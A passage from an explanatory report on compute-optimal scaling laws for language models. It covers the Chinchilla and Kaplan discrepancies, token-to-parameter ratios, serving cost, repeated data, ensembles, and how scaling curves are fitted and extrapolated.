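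The comparison was imperfect. By the 6ND estimate, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher. DeepMind had also switched to AdamW, a newer rule for turning errors into parameter updates, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and changed the tokenizer slightly. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the first two changes lowered the loss by themselves, so some of Chinchilla's lead is not due to its size.

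In the refitted formula, the split of compute between model size and data still has a large effect on loss. The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, with 0.132 of that due to limited data and only 0.050 due to limited size. It predicts 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla's extra compute accounts for only about a sixth of the difference. With an ideal split, a model could have reached Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute.

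DeepMind's test compared only two large models, so it could show that one token per parameter was far too few, but not that 20 was better than 60. By the refitted formula, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens (60 per parameter) would have finished with a loss less than 0.004 above the lowest possible for the budget. Distinguishing between ratios of 20 and 60 would have taken more large training runs than DeepMind could reasonably pay for.

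### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule, of about 130 billion tokens, for every model. After 10 billion tokens, the learning rate had hardly fallen, so the loss was higher than a run planned for 10 billion tokens would have reached. Using these intermediate losses made short runs look worse than they should have. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a version of this explanation, citing losses measured early in unfinished runs. Two studies from 2024 tested the schedule directly and found that it made little difference to the best split between model size and data.

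Pearce and Song started with the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token and which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their parameter counts. If a network keeps the same proportions as it grows, the table grows only as the cube root of the number of other parameters. The table has nearly five million parameters when the rest of the network has one million. The two parts are equal at about ten million each, and when the rest has 1.5 billion, the table adds less than 4%. A tenfold increase in total size, from 5.7 million to 57 million parameters, therefore looks like a 41-fold increase when the table is left out.

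Leaving out the table also makes small models seem to need less compute to train than they do. As a result, the estimated best model size is too small at low budgets and grows too quickly as budgets rise.

To see how much this mattered, Pearce and Song calculated the exponent for the best model size from their 20 imaginary models of the 2020 sizes, leaving out the embeddings. It was 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with the refit, close to 0.73, although the formula behind the numbers has an exponent of about a half. They then trained five tiny models of up to 4.6 million parameters. With all parameters counted, the exponent was 0.49, and changing the learning-rate schedule moved it only between 0.46 and 0.49. Without the embeddings, it was 0.74.

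In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment by Kaplan and colleagues and corrected it one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before correcting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73.

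| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close imitation of the 2020 experiment | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered over the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The output layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. It is as large as the embedding table, and the two can share parameters, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues left out both when counting parameters. But looking up a token in the embedding table takes almost no arithmetic, while the output layer does as much arithmetic per parameter as any other layer. Leaving out the output layer understated the size of Porian and colleagues' smallest model by 94% and their largest by 8%.

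Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small compute budgets, this was longer than an ideal training run, so models had to train on extra tokens to finish it. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

For their last correction, Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one further setting separately for each model size. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the best models for small budgets had made only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. After tuning, the smallest model got batches of about 41,000 tokens. The exponent was then about a half, and the model size predicted for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. With every correction made, the best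 ratio on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter, whereas in the imitation of the 2020 set-up it had fallen from about 1,500 at the smallest budget to 8 at the largest.

All these faults distorted the results most for small models. They made the best small models look too small and the amount of data they needed look too large. This made the line too steep, which caused large errors when developers extended it to models a hundred times larger. Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found, but Porian and colleagues got the exponent of a half without it.

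The two 2024 studies agree on the exponent and on the minor role of the schedule, but not on how much of the gap the counting explains. Pearce and Song consider the counting, combined with the small size of the models, to be the main cause and enough to produce the 0.73 exponent. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the output layer removed only about 40% of the gap, and changes to warm-up and tuning removed most of the rest.

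Part of the disagreement comes from the two studies' different starting points. Kaplan and colleagues' batch-size correction had already achieved much of what tuning would. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old counting and warm-up, they got 0.72. That leaves counting and warm-up to explain the fall from 0.73 to 0.50, and Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of it to counting. Their simulation could not have detected a warm-up problem, because it took its losses from DeepMind's formula, and their own training runs used about a thousandth of the compute. The longer list of causes is therefore better supported, though both studies put counting first.

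The newest evidence gives more weight to tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, and all six ways of counting they tried gave a reasonable law. But no law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, and getting an accurate one took 256. However, they judged each law by how well it predicted the loss of larger models, and a way of counting can predict that loss well and still bias the advice on model size.

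### How firm is 20 tokens per parameter?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 models in the Chinchilla paper from the dimensions of their networks. None matched the published figure, and the largest discrepancy was 15.2%. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters still stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. They then distorted the sizes on purpose. Multiplying them all by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made the ratio drift as budgets grew, and leaving out an embedding table has a similar effect.

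The equal-compute method, probably the most widely used of the three, fits a symmetrical parabola to the curve of loss against model size. Unless α equals β, the curve is steeper on one side than the other, so the parabola's lowest point misses the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this happens even with noise-free data. For DeepMind's formula, the error is only about 4% when the models range from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size.

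The error can be larger in real experiments. Czech and colleagues compared the parabolas with a direct fit of the formula, using the published runs behind Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. For the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did, which would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Most of the error disappeared when the researchers excluded curves that were nearly flat or had most of their models on one side of the minimum.

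A 60% error in the amount of data did so little harm because the loss changes slowly near the best model size. At Gopher's budget, the refitted formula gives a loss only 0.005 above the minimum for a model twice the best size (about 5 tokens per parameter) or half the best size (about 74). Either choice wastes about 16% of the compute. A small research group can ignore that, but on a $100 million training run it comes to $16 million.

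The uncertainty also grows as the compute budget moves further from those in the experiments. For a budget of 10^26 FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with a range from 4 tokens per parameter (2 trillion parameters and 8 trillion tokens) to 40 (650 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens). Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of a bend in their results at high compute and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for large budgets.

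Li and colleagues found in their survey that studies of other models and datasets have reached different ratios. The reasons are often unclear. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.58 for model size on OpenWebText2 and attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues measured 0.52 on the same dataset and suspected that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the data.

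Even a perfectly measured ratio of training data to model size would only give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, ignoring the cost of running the model afterwards. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it was also much cheaper to run.

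## Adjusting the choice for serving cost and scarce data

Running a chatbot with millions of users can cost more than training it, which makes a smaller model trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter the better choice. The rule of 20 also assumes an unlimited supply of new text. When text runs short, developers have to train on the same text more than once, and researchers still disagree about how large the model should then be.

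### Lifetime cost

Answering users' requests, which developers call serving or inference, takes only a forward pass, which is two of training's six operations per parameter for each token. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and then serves S tokens therefore uses about

6ND + 2NS

S counts both the tokens users send and the tokens the model writes over its lifetime. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) fixed a target loss and looked for the N and D that reach it with the least lifetime compute. The answer is the Chinchilla optimum if serving is ignored, but there is no simple formula once serving is included, so they solved the problem numerically.

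Take the best model for Gopher's budget by the refitted law, which has 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.33 trillion tokens. Halving its size raises the loss from limited size from 0.081 to 0.103. To keep the total loss at 1.97, the loss from limited data has to fall from 0.077 to 0.055, which takes

(0.0766 / 0.0546)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.5

times as many tokens, or about 3.4 trillion. Training the smaller model costs about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP more. Each served token then costs 2 × 36 billion = 7.2 × 10^10 FLOP less, so the smaller model repays the difference after

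(1.5 × 10^23) / (7.2 × 10^10) ≈ 2.1 trillion

served tokens. At 5 billion tokens a day, that takes about 14 months. The table adds a model half as large again. All three reach the same loss, and compute is in units of 10^23 FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Lifetime compute, 10 trillion tokens served | Lifetime compute, 100 trillion served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 5.7 | 20 | 150 |
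| 36 billion | 3.4 trillion | 7.2 | 14 | 79 |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 26 | 29 | 62 |

Halving the model's size a second time requires seven times as much text and produces a net saving only after the model has served about 52 trillion tokens. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach the target loss with any amount of text, because the loss from its limited size alone would exceed the target.

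Sardana and colleagues used the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper. In their main example, a developer expects to serve 2 trillion tokens and trains a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 13-billion one, which saves 17% of lifetime compute. With the refitted constants, the same swap would save about 28%.

They also trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to see whether very long training still helps. The smallest trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling. But the loss fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. Most of DeepMind's runs were in that range. The table's estimate of 3.4 trillion tokens (93 per parameter) is therefore safer than the estimate of 24 trillion (about 1,300 per parameter), which is probably too low.

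The developer also has to guess S before training starts. If a better model replaces the 36-billion-parameter one after it has served only 500 billion tokens, the developer will have used about 18% more compute than the larger model would have needed. Sardana and colleagues assumed that models with the same loss attract the same demand, though they noted that a smaller model responds faster and may attract more demand.

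### What developers chose

Meta cited cheaper serving as a reason for the small models in its first Llama family. It later trained the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters. By the refitted law, a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. Llama 3 8B uses about a quarter as much compute to serve each token, so its total compute for training and serving would be lower after about 11 trillion served tokens. This figure is rough because the law was fitted to DeepMind's text and networks rather than Meta's.

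Most of the ratios below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models.

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
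| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use only about 3% to 6% of their parameters on each token. Counting all their parameters gives 22 training tokens per parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 16 for Kimi K2. The parameters in use determine the compute per served token, but the rule of 20 tokens per parameter came from models that use every parameter on every token, so neither count is directly comparable with it.

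According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to parameters in models anyone can download grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025, and recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate it.

Developers often train every model in a family on the same text, so the smallest models can have high ratios of training tokens to parameters for reasons other than serving cost. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian-first models all trained on 131 billion tokens. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, has a ratio of 22, and the smallest, with 160 million, has a ratio of 791.

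### Repeating the text

Training small models for longer uses up text faster, and even the Chinchilla rule needs twice the data for every fourfold increase in compute. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by only about 3%. Most languages already have too little text. For example, a filtered collection of web pages in Basque or Slovenian may contain only about 100 million tokens.

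The obvious remedy for scarce data is to train on the same text more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much the extra passes help (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and processed up to 900 billion tokens, and some runs lasted up to 1,500 epochs.

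Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens with a smaller number, the effective data D′. If a dataset has U different tokens and the model makes R passes, then

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*)).

The fitted constant R\* was about 15, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. The table gives the result in multiples of the dataset's size.

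| Passes | Tokens processed | Fresh tokens of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 16 |

Training on a dataset four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that made one pass over 178 billion. Returns diminish quickly after about 16 passes, and by this formula repeating a dataset can never help more than having 16 times as much fresh text.

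Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeated text loses half its value sooner than Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts. They compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, using models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300 per parameter. The formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

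Chai and Xiong also found that, for the same number of passes, repeating one portion of the dataset many times before moving to the next led to a considerably higher loss than going through the whole dataset repeatedly.

### When repetition does harm

The formula for effective data has a more serious fault. Under the formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, but in practice it can raise the loss on new text. This is called overfitting, and it happens when the model learns accidents of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw it in runs with 44 passes, but Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's group left out most such runs when fitting the formula.

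Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, counted repeated tokens at full value and added a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R−1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ.

The last term is zero for a single pass. It grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks when there is more text. The fitted δ was above 1, so each extra pass does more damage than the one before. The researchers fitted the formula to hundreds of training runs, using models of up to a billion parameters and up to 16 passes.

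They then trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The larger model with fewer passes clearly did best, although Muennighoff and colleagues had advised developers to put most extra compute into more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants. Muennighoff and colleagues' law also treats parameters beyond the Chinchilla optimum as less useful, and its constants for single-pass training came from DeepMind's runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted those constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs, this discount on extra parameters almost vanished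 and the two analyses agreed.

A fixed dataset may still limit the useful size of a model. Chai and Xiong's fit for 500 million tokens predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and about five passes over the data, with a higher loss if either number increases. That limit can't be general, because Lovelace and colleagues' 2.2-billion-parameter model beat all their smaller ones on the same amount of text. It probably depends on the training settings, which Chai and Xiong deliberately kept the same.

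Weight decay is the most important of these settings. It pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for the model to memorise details. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%, though it raised the loss when the model made only one pass through the data.

Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each model size, on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

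L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is in billions. This removes the limit on useful size but leaves little to gain. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 of the value for an infinitely large model.

### Ensembles and the Q Labs law

Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same text whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With an unlimited number of these models, the estimated limit was 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for ensembles.

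Averaging helps because part of each model's error comes from its random starting values and the order of its training text. In the simplified mathematical model of Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, an ensemble of M models has an expected error of

shared error + (individual error)/M.

Combining more models removes the error specific to each one, but not the error they share from learning from the same text. In experiments with real language models trained on 100 million tokens, Yang and colleagues found that four models combined had a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide, for the same compute.

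The research group Q Labs combined these findings in a paper by Baron and colleagues (2026). Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, explain the resulting law. It takes the formula with the overfitting penalty and subtracts a term for the gain from an ensemble:

[F/(N^ν·U^ε·R^ρ)]·(1 − 1/M)^μ.

The gain is zero for one model and rises towards a ceiling as the number of models, M, grows. Q Labs also fitted rules for increasing weight decay with model size and the number of passes over the data, so its law describes models with suitable settings at every size. Under this law, a developer with a fixed dataset and growing compute should increase model size, the number of passes and the number of models together.

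For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives 250 billion parameters regardless of compute. At 10^29 FLOP, the Q Labs law gives about 7,000 times as many, or roughly 1.7 quadrillion, summed over all the networks in the ensemble. By the 6ND estimate, 10^29 FLOP is enough to train that many parameters for only about two passes through the text, but Vegesna and colleagues say that each model makes several. The total presumably counts some networks more than once, because Q Labs also builds ensembles from copies of one network saved at different points in its training, and these copies require no extra training compute.

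This is a very long extrapolation. Vegesna and colleagues illustrate their fit with runs on 50 million tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times as many. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in an exponent for dataset size changes the result about threefold. Q Labs tested its rules for the training settings at 16 times the compute used to fit them, and the loss was within 0.01 of the best it could find. But 10^29 FLOP is about 2,600 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which itself took far more compute than these experiments.

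Q Labs has come closer to the extreme ratio of parameters to text. In its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total trained on 100 million tokens, or 180 parameters per token, and matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. The prescription for 5 trillion tokens is a little over 300 parameters per token, less than twice the ratio Q Labs tried. The evidence supports very large ensembles for small datasets much better than it supports the figure of 7,000 for a large one.

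An ensemble of that size would also be expensive to serve, since every model has to process every token. Developers can reduce this cost by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the predictions of a larger model or an ensemble. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single model with 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's total. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, and its loss was still below 3.43.

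## Running small models and fitting the curve

A scaling law applies only to one kind of model, data and training, so a developer planning a large run usually has to fit a new one. The measurements for the fit come from a scaling ladder, a series of small training runs of increasing size. The developer fixes the data and the network design, chooses the sizes, finds good training settings for each size, and trains every model to the end of its schedule. The developer then fits a formula to the smaller runs and checks it against the largest run in the ladder. If the formula predicts that run well, the developer extends the curve to the planned run and puts an uncertainty interval around the forecast.

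Published studies often skip some of these steps or don't describe them. Li and colleagues surveyed what each of 51 papers supplied and found many of the resulting laws hard to reproduce.

| What the paper supplies | Papers |
|---|---|
| A fitted formula | 45 |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the formula's variables | 36 |
| A description of how the models were tested | 29 |
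| A description of how the curve was fitted | 28 |
| The code for the analysis | 19 |
| The measured results or the saved models | 17 |

When Li and colleagues tried to fit the joint formula from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study, the best amount of training data consistently came out as a single token. They suspected this was partly because the 2020 paper gives few details of its fitting method.

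### Choosing the sizes

All the models on a ladder share the same training text mixture, tokenizer and type of network. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ladder that the chip company Cerebras trained for its Celerity models. Cerebras trained each of the five sizes three times, at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Width of each layer | Layers | Compute, relative to the smallest |
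|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 640 | 13 | 1 |
| 500 million | 896 | 17 | 3 |
| 900 million | 1,152 | 23 | 9 |
| 1.8 billion | 1,536 | 30 | 36 |
| 3.9 billion | 2,048 | 40 | 169 |

If the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, a model a tenth of the size takes a tenth of the text and a hundredth of the compute to train. The four smaller Celerity models combined took less than a third as much compute to train as the largest.

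A ladder like this forecasts the loss at one ratio of tokens to parameters. To find the best ratio, the developer has to train models on both sides of it. Li and colleagues showed this by refitting the Chinchilla formula to parts of three collections of runs. For large budgets, they got a best ratio below 18 tokens per parameter when they used only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they used only runs with at least 22. Leaving out the largest models also changed the estimated ratio a lot.

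Researchers have not agreed on how many runs to use or how far a curve can be extrapolated. The surveyed studies that reported a number fitted their laws to between 4 and several hundred runs, usually fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 surveyed studies trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues expect a few widely spaced sizes to be more informative than many close together. An error at the smallest or largest size tilts the whole curve much more than an error near the middle.

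### Tuning each size

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size, and their best values change with scale. If the small models on a ladder have poor settings and the large ones have good settings, the loss appears to fall faster with scale than it really does, and the forecast is too optimistic. The opposite mistake makes the forecast too pessimistic. Li and colleagues tested this on their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Using one learning rate for every size, instead of the best one for each, changed the scaling law dramatically, and the change depended on which rate they used.

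Lourie and colleagues measured how much searching for good settings is enough for their models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. They checked each law at 67 million and 134 million parameters, and ran a final test at 268 million. For each size, they tried random combinations of settings and kept the best.

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Results too scattered for a reliable fit |
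| 64 | A clear law, but weak forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need this much searching because good settings are rare. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. Four tries therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one of them, and 16 tries have a 73% chance. At 134 million parameters the share was 28.1%, so four tries are enough for a 73% chance. The target is also loose, because 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 in loss per token if a token is about four characters long. A tenfold increase in compute often improves the loss by less than that.

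The search takes relatively little compute. If the data grows in proportion to the parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Doing 256 runs at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters therefore takes about a third as much compute as a single billion-parameter run.

Lowering the learning rate to near zero by the end of each run also improved the forecasts. Training computes each update from one batch of text, so every update contains some random error. At a high learning rate, these errors keep pushing the parameters away from their best values. As the rate falls, the errors average out and the loss drops. Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the rate this way cut the squared error of their test forecasts by 98%, while tuning separately for each combination of model size and data cut it by 50%. Porian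 and colleagues had found that the schedule hardly affects the best split between parameters and tokens, so it matters much more for predicting the loss than for choosing that split.

### Carrying the settings upward

Running 256 trials of a very large model would be too expensive, so its settings have to be chosen using small ones. One method, Greg Yang and colleagues' maximal update parametrisation (µP), builds the network so that the best settings stay the same as its width grows. Width is the number of values each layer passes to the next.

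Each of those values is a sum over all the values coming in, so a layer 16 times as wide has 16 times as many terms in each sum. At the start of training the parameters are random and the terms partly cancel, so the sum is typically only four times as large, and starting with parameters a quarter of the size corrects for this growth. The updates made during training tend to push the terms in the same direction, so their combined effect is 16 times as large. With Adam, the usual rule for updating parameters, the learning rate for these layers has to be a sixteenth as large to compensate. µP makes such corrections automatically, so the developer can tune one base learning rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one. A later version, CompleteP, extends the method to depth. Bergsma and colleagues found CompleteP more efficient and reliable than µP.

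But µP does not correct for longer training. Several groups found that the best learning rate falls as the amount of data grows, even with µP. In the other method, which accounts for this, the developer finds the best learning rate at several small scales, fits a power law to those rates, and uses the fit to predict the best rate for the large run. Porian and colleagues chose their learning rates and batch sizes this way.

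Theory can help with the exponent in a scaling law for the learning rate. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues from the mathematics of simpler optimisation problems that the learning rate should fall as one over the square root of the number of updates. Training for 100 times as many updates would then require a tenth of the learning rate. Microsoft used an exponent of 0.573 instead of 0.5 on a recent ladder, which would reduce the learning rate to about 7% of its original value. With 10,000 times as many updates, the two rules would give learning rates a factor of two apart, so extrapolating a fitted law for settings adds its own error.

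Bergsma and colleagues combined the methods, using CompleteP for width and depth and a fitted law for weight decay. With weight decay λ and learning rate η, the parameters behave like a running average of roughly the last 1/(ηλ) updates. In earlier experiments, the best length for this average, as a fraction of the run, depended only on the number of tokens per parameter. If that ratio is fixed across a ladder of models, a developer can find the best fraction on a small model and use it for the rest.

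Lourie and colleagues say many of these methods work reasonably well, probably because large models are less sensitive to their settings. They tried several formulas for how the best settings shift with scale, and none consistently beat assuming that the best settings stay the same. But their largest model had only 268 million parameters, so this result is weak support for keeping the same settings in a run thousands of times larger.

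### Fitting the curve

Before fitting the curve, the developer has to count parameters and compute in the same way for every run, including the planned one. In Li and colleagues' tests, replacing an exact count of operations with the approximation 6ND made no visible difference. But leaving the embedding table out of the count distorted the law, at least for Porian and colleagues' models.

The fitting program then looks for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues measured closeness with the Huber loss, which squares small errors and counts larger ones roughly in proportion to their size. This makes a single failed run less able to dominate the fit than it would be if all errors were squared. If the switch comes at an error of 0.1%, a run that misses by 1% counts 19 times as much as one that misses by 0.1%, whereas squaring both errors would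 make it count 100 times as much. Li and colleagues found that the choice of error measure affected the law less than many other choices did, although the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

Many studies take logarithms and fit a straight line, which is simpler. Li and colleagues advise against this because taking logarithms changes how much each error counts in the fit. The method also works only for a formula without a floor.

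With a floor, the program has to search from a starting guess, and it can stop at a curve that isn't the best fit. Developers usually start from many guesses and keep the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues used 4,500. Li and colleagues later fitted the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from DeepMind's chart. When they started from the published Chinchilla constants, the search returned almost the same constants, but a search from all 4,500 starting points found a curve that fitted the runs better. A developer who starts from a famous result can therefore appear to confirm it even when another curve fits better.

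The largest runs should stay out of the fit until the end, because only they show how the formula behaves beyond the data it was fitted to. Most studies in the survey did not meaningfully test their law.

The last step is to calculate an interval for the forecast. A common method is to refit the formula many times to random selections of the runs and see how much the forecast changes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) fits the formula 100 times, each time to a random half of the runs, and uses the middle 90% of the predictions as the interval. This kind of interval measures the effect of chance in the runs but doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

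### An invented ladder

Suppose a developer trains four models and wants to forecast a run of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the largest of the four. The first four losses below are invented measurements, and the other numbers are forecasts.

| Compute (FLOP) | Measured loss | Forecast with a floor | Forecast without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.200 | | |
| 10^19 | 2.762 | | |
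| 10^20 | 2.452 | | |
| 10^21 | 2.232 | | |
| 10^22 | | 2.08 | 2.03 |
| 10^23 | | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| 10^24 | | 1.89 | 1.68 |

Because the budgets are evenly spaced, a pocket calculator is enough to fit the curve. The loss falls by 0.438, then 0.310, then 0.220, and each fall is about 0.71 times the one before, so the exponent is −log10(0.71), or about 0.15. The next three falls should be 0.156, 0.110 and 0.078, which brings the loss at 10^24 FLOP to 1.89. If the falls continued forever, those still to come would add up to about 0.53, so the floor is about 2.23 − 0.53 = 1.70.

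The last column comes from a power law without a floor, fitted to the two largest runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 2.232/2.452 = 0.910, so the forecast after three such increases is 1.68. That is below the floor of 1.70, so no model of any size could reach it.

Holding out the largest run would have exposed the mistake. A curve with a floor, fitted to the first three losses, predicts 2.233 for the fourth, and the measured value is 2.232. A line through the second and third losses, with no floor, predicts 2.177, which is 2.5% too low. By 10^24 FLOP, the same method is 11% too low.

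These measurements follow the formula exactly, but real ones wouldn't. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, chance alone typically changed the final loss by about 0.02. If the largest run's loss had been 0.02 higher, the best fit to all four losses would put the floor at 1.80 and the forecast at 1.95. If it had been 0.02 lower, the floor would be about 1.56 and the forecast 1.82. A chance difference of 0.02 in one run therefore moves the forecast by about three times as much, and the floor by even more.

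### Long extrapolations

Lourie and colleagues saw the same thing in real runs. They fitted several laws to separate samples, each with 128 runs per model size at four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data but spread apart further out, because their estimates of the floor varied so much. Forecasts over about one order of magnitude had worked, but Lourie and colleagues warn against choosing between two designs by extending both curves a long way and picking the lower one, since that mostly compares two poor estimates of the floor.

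Companies use scaling studies to choose between designs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes a "scaling-focused framework" for pretraining decisions. Lourie and colleagues tried this kind of study to compare two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network at a steady size. The original design puts these layers after each block, and most later designs put them before.

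Putting them before the block gave better results over the sizes tested and made the models easier to tune. When the curves were fitted with a separate floor for each design, the older design appeared to overtake this newer one at sizes larger than those tested, but it never did when both shared one floor. Lourie and colleagues recommended the newer design because its advantage appeared near the sizes tested, where the curves are most reliable.

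### A formula that includes batch size

Li and Maddison tried to improve long forecasts with a different formula. The Chinchilla formula includes parameters and tokens but not batch size, although training on the same text in a few large batches can give a different loss than training in many small ones. Their noisy quadratic system predicts the loss from the number of parameters N, the batch size B and the number of updates K.

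It treats learning as a long list of separate patterns, in order of importance. Before training, pattern number n adds P/n^p to the loss. A model with N parameters can learn only the first N patterns, so the rest add

P/(N+1)^p + P/(N+2)^p + …

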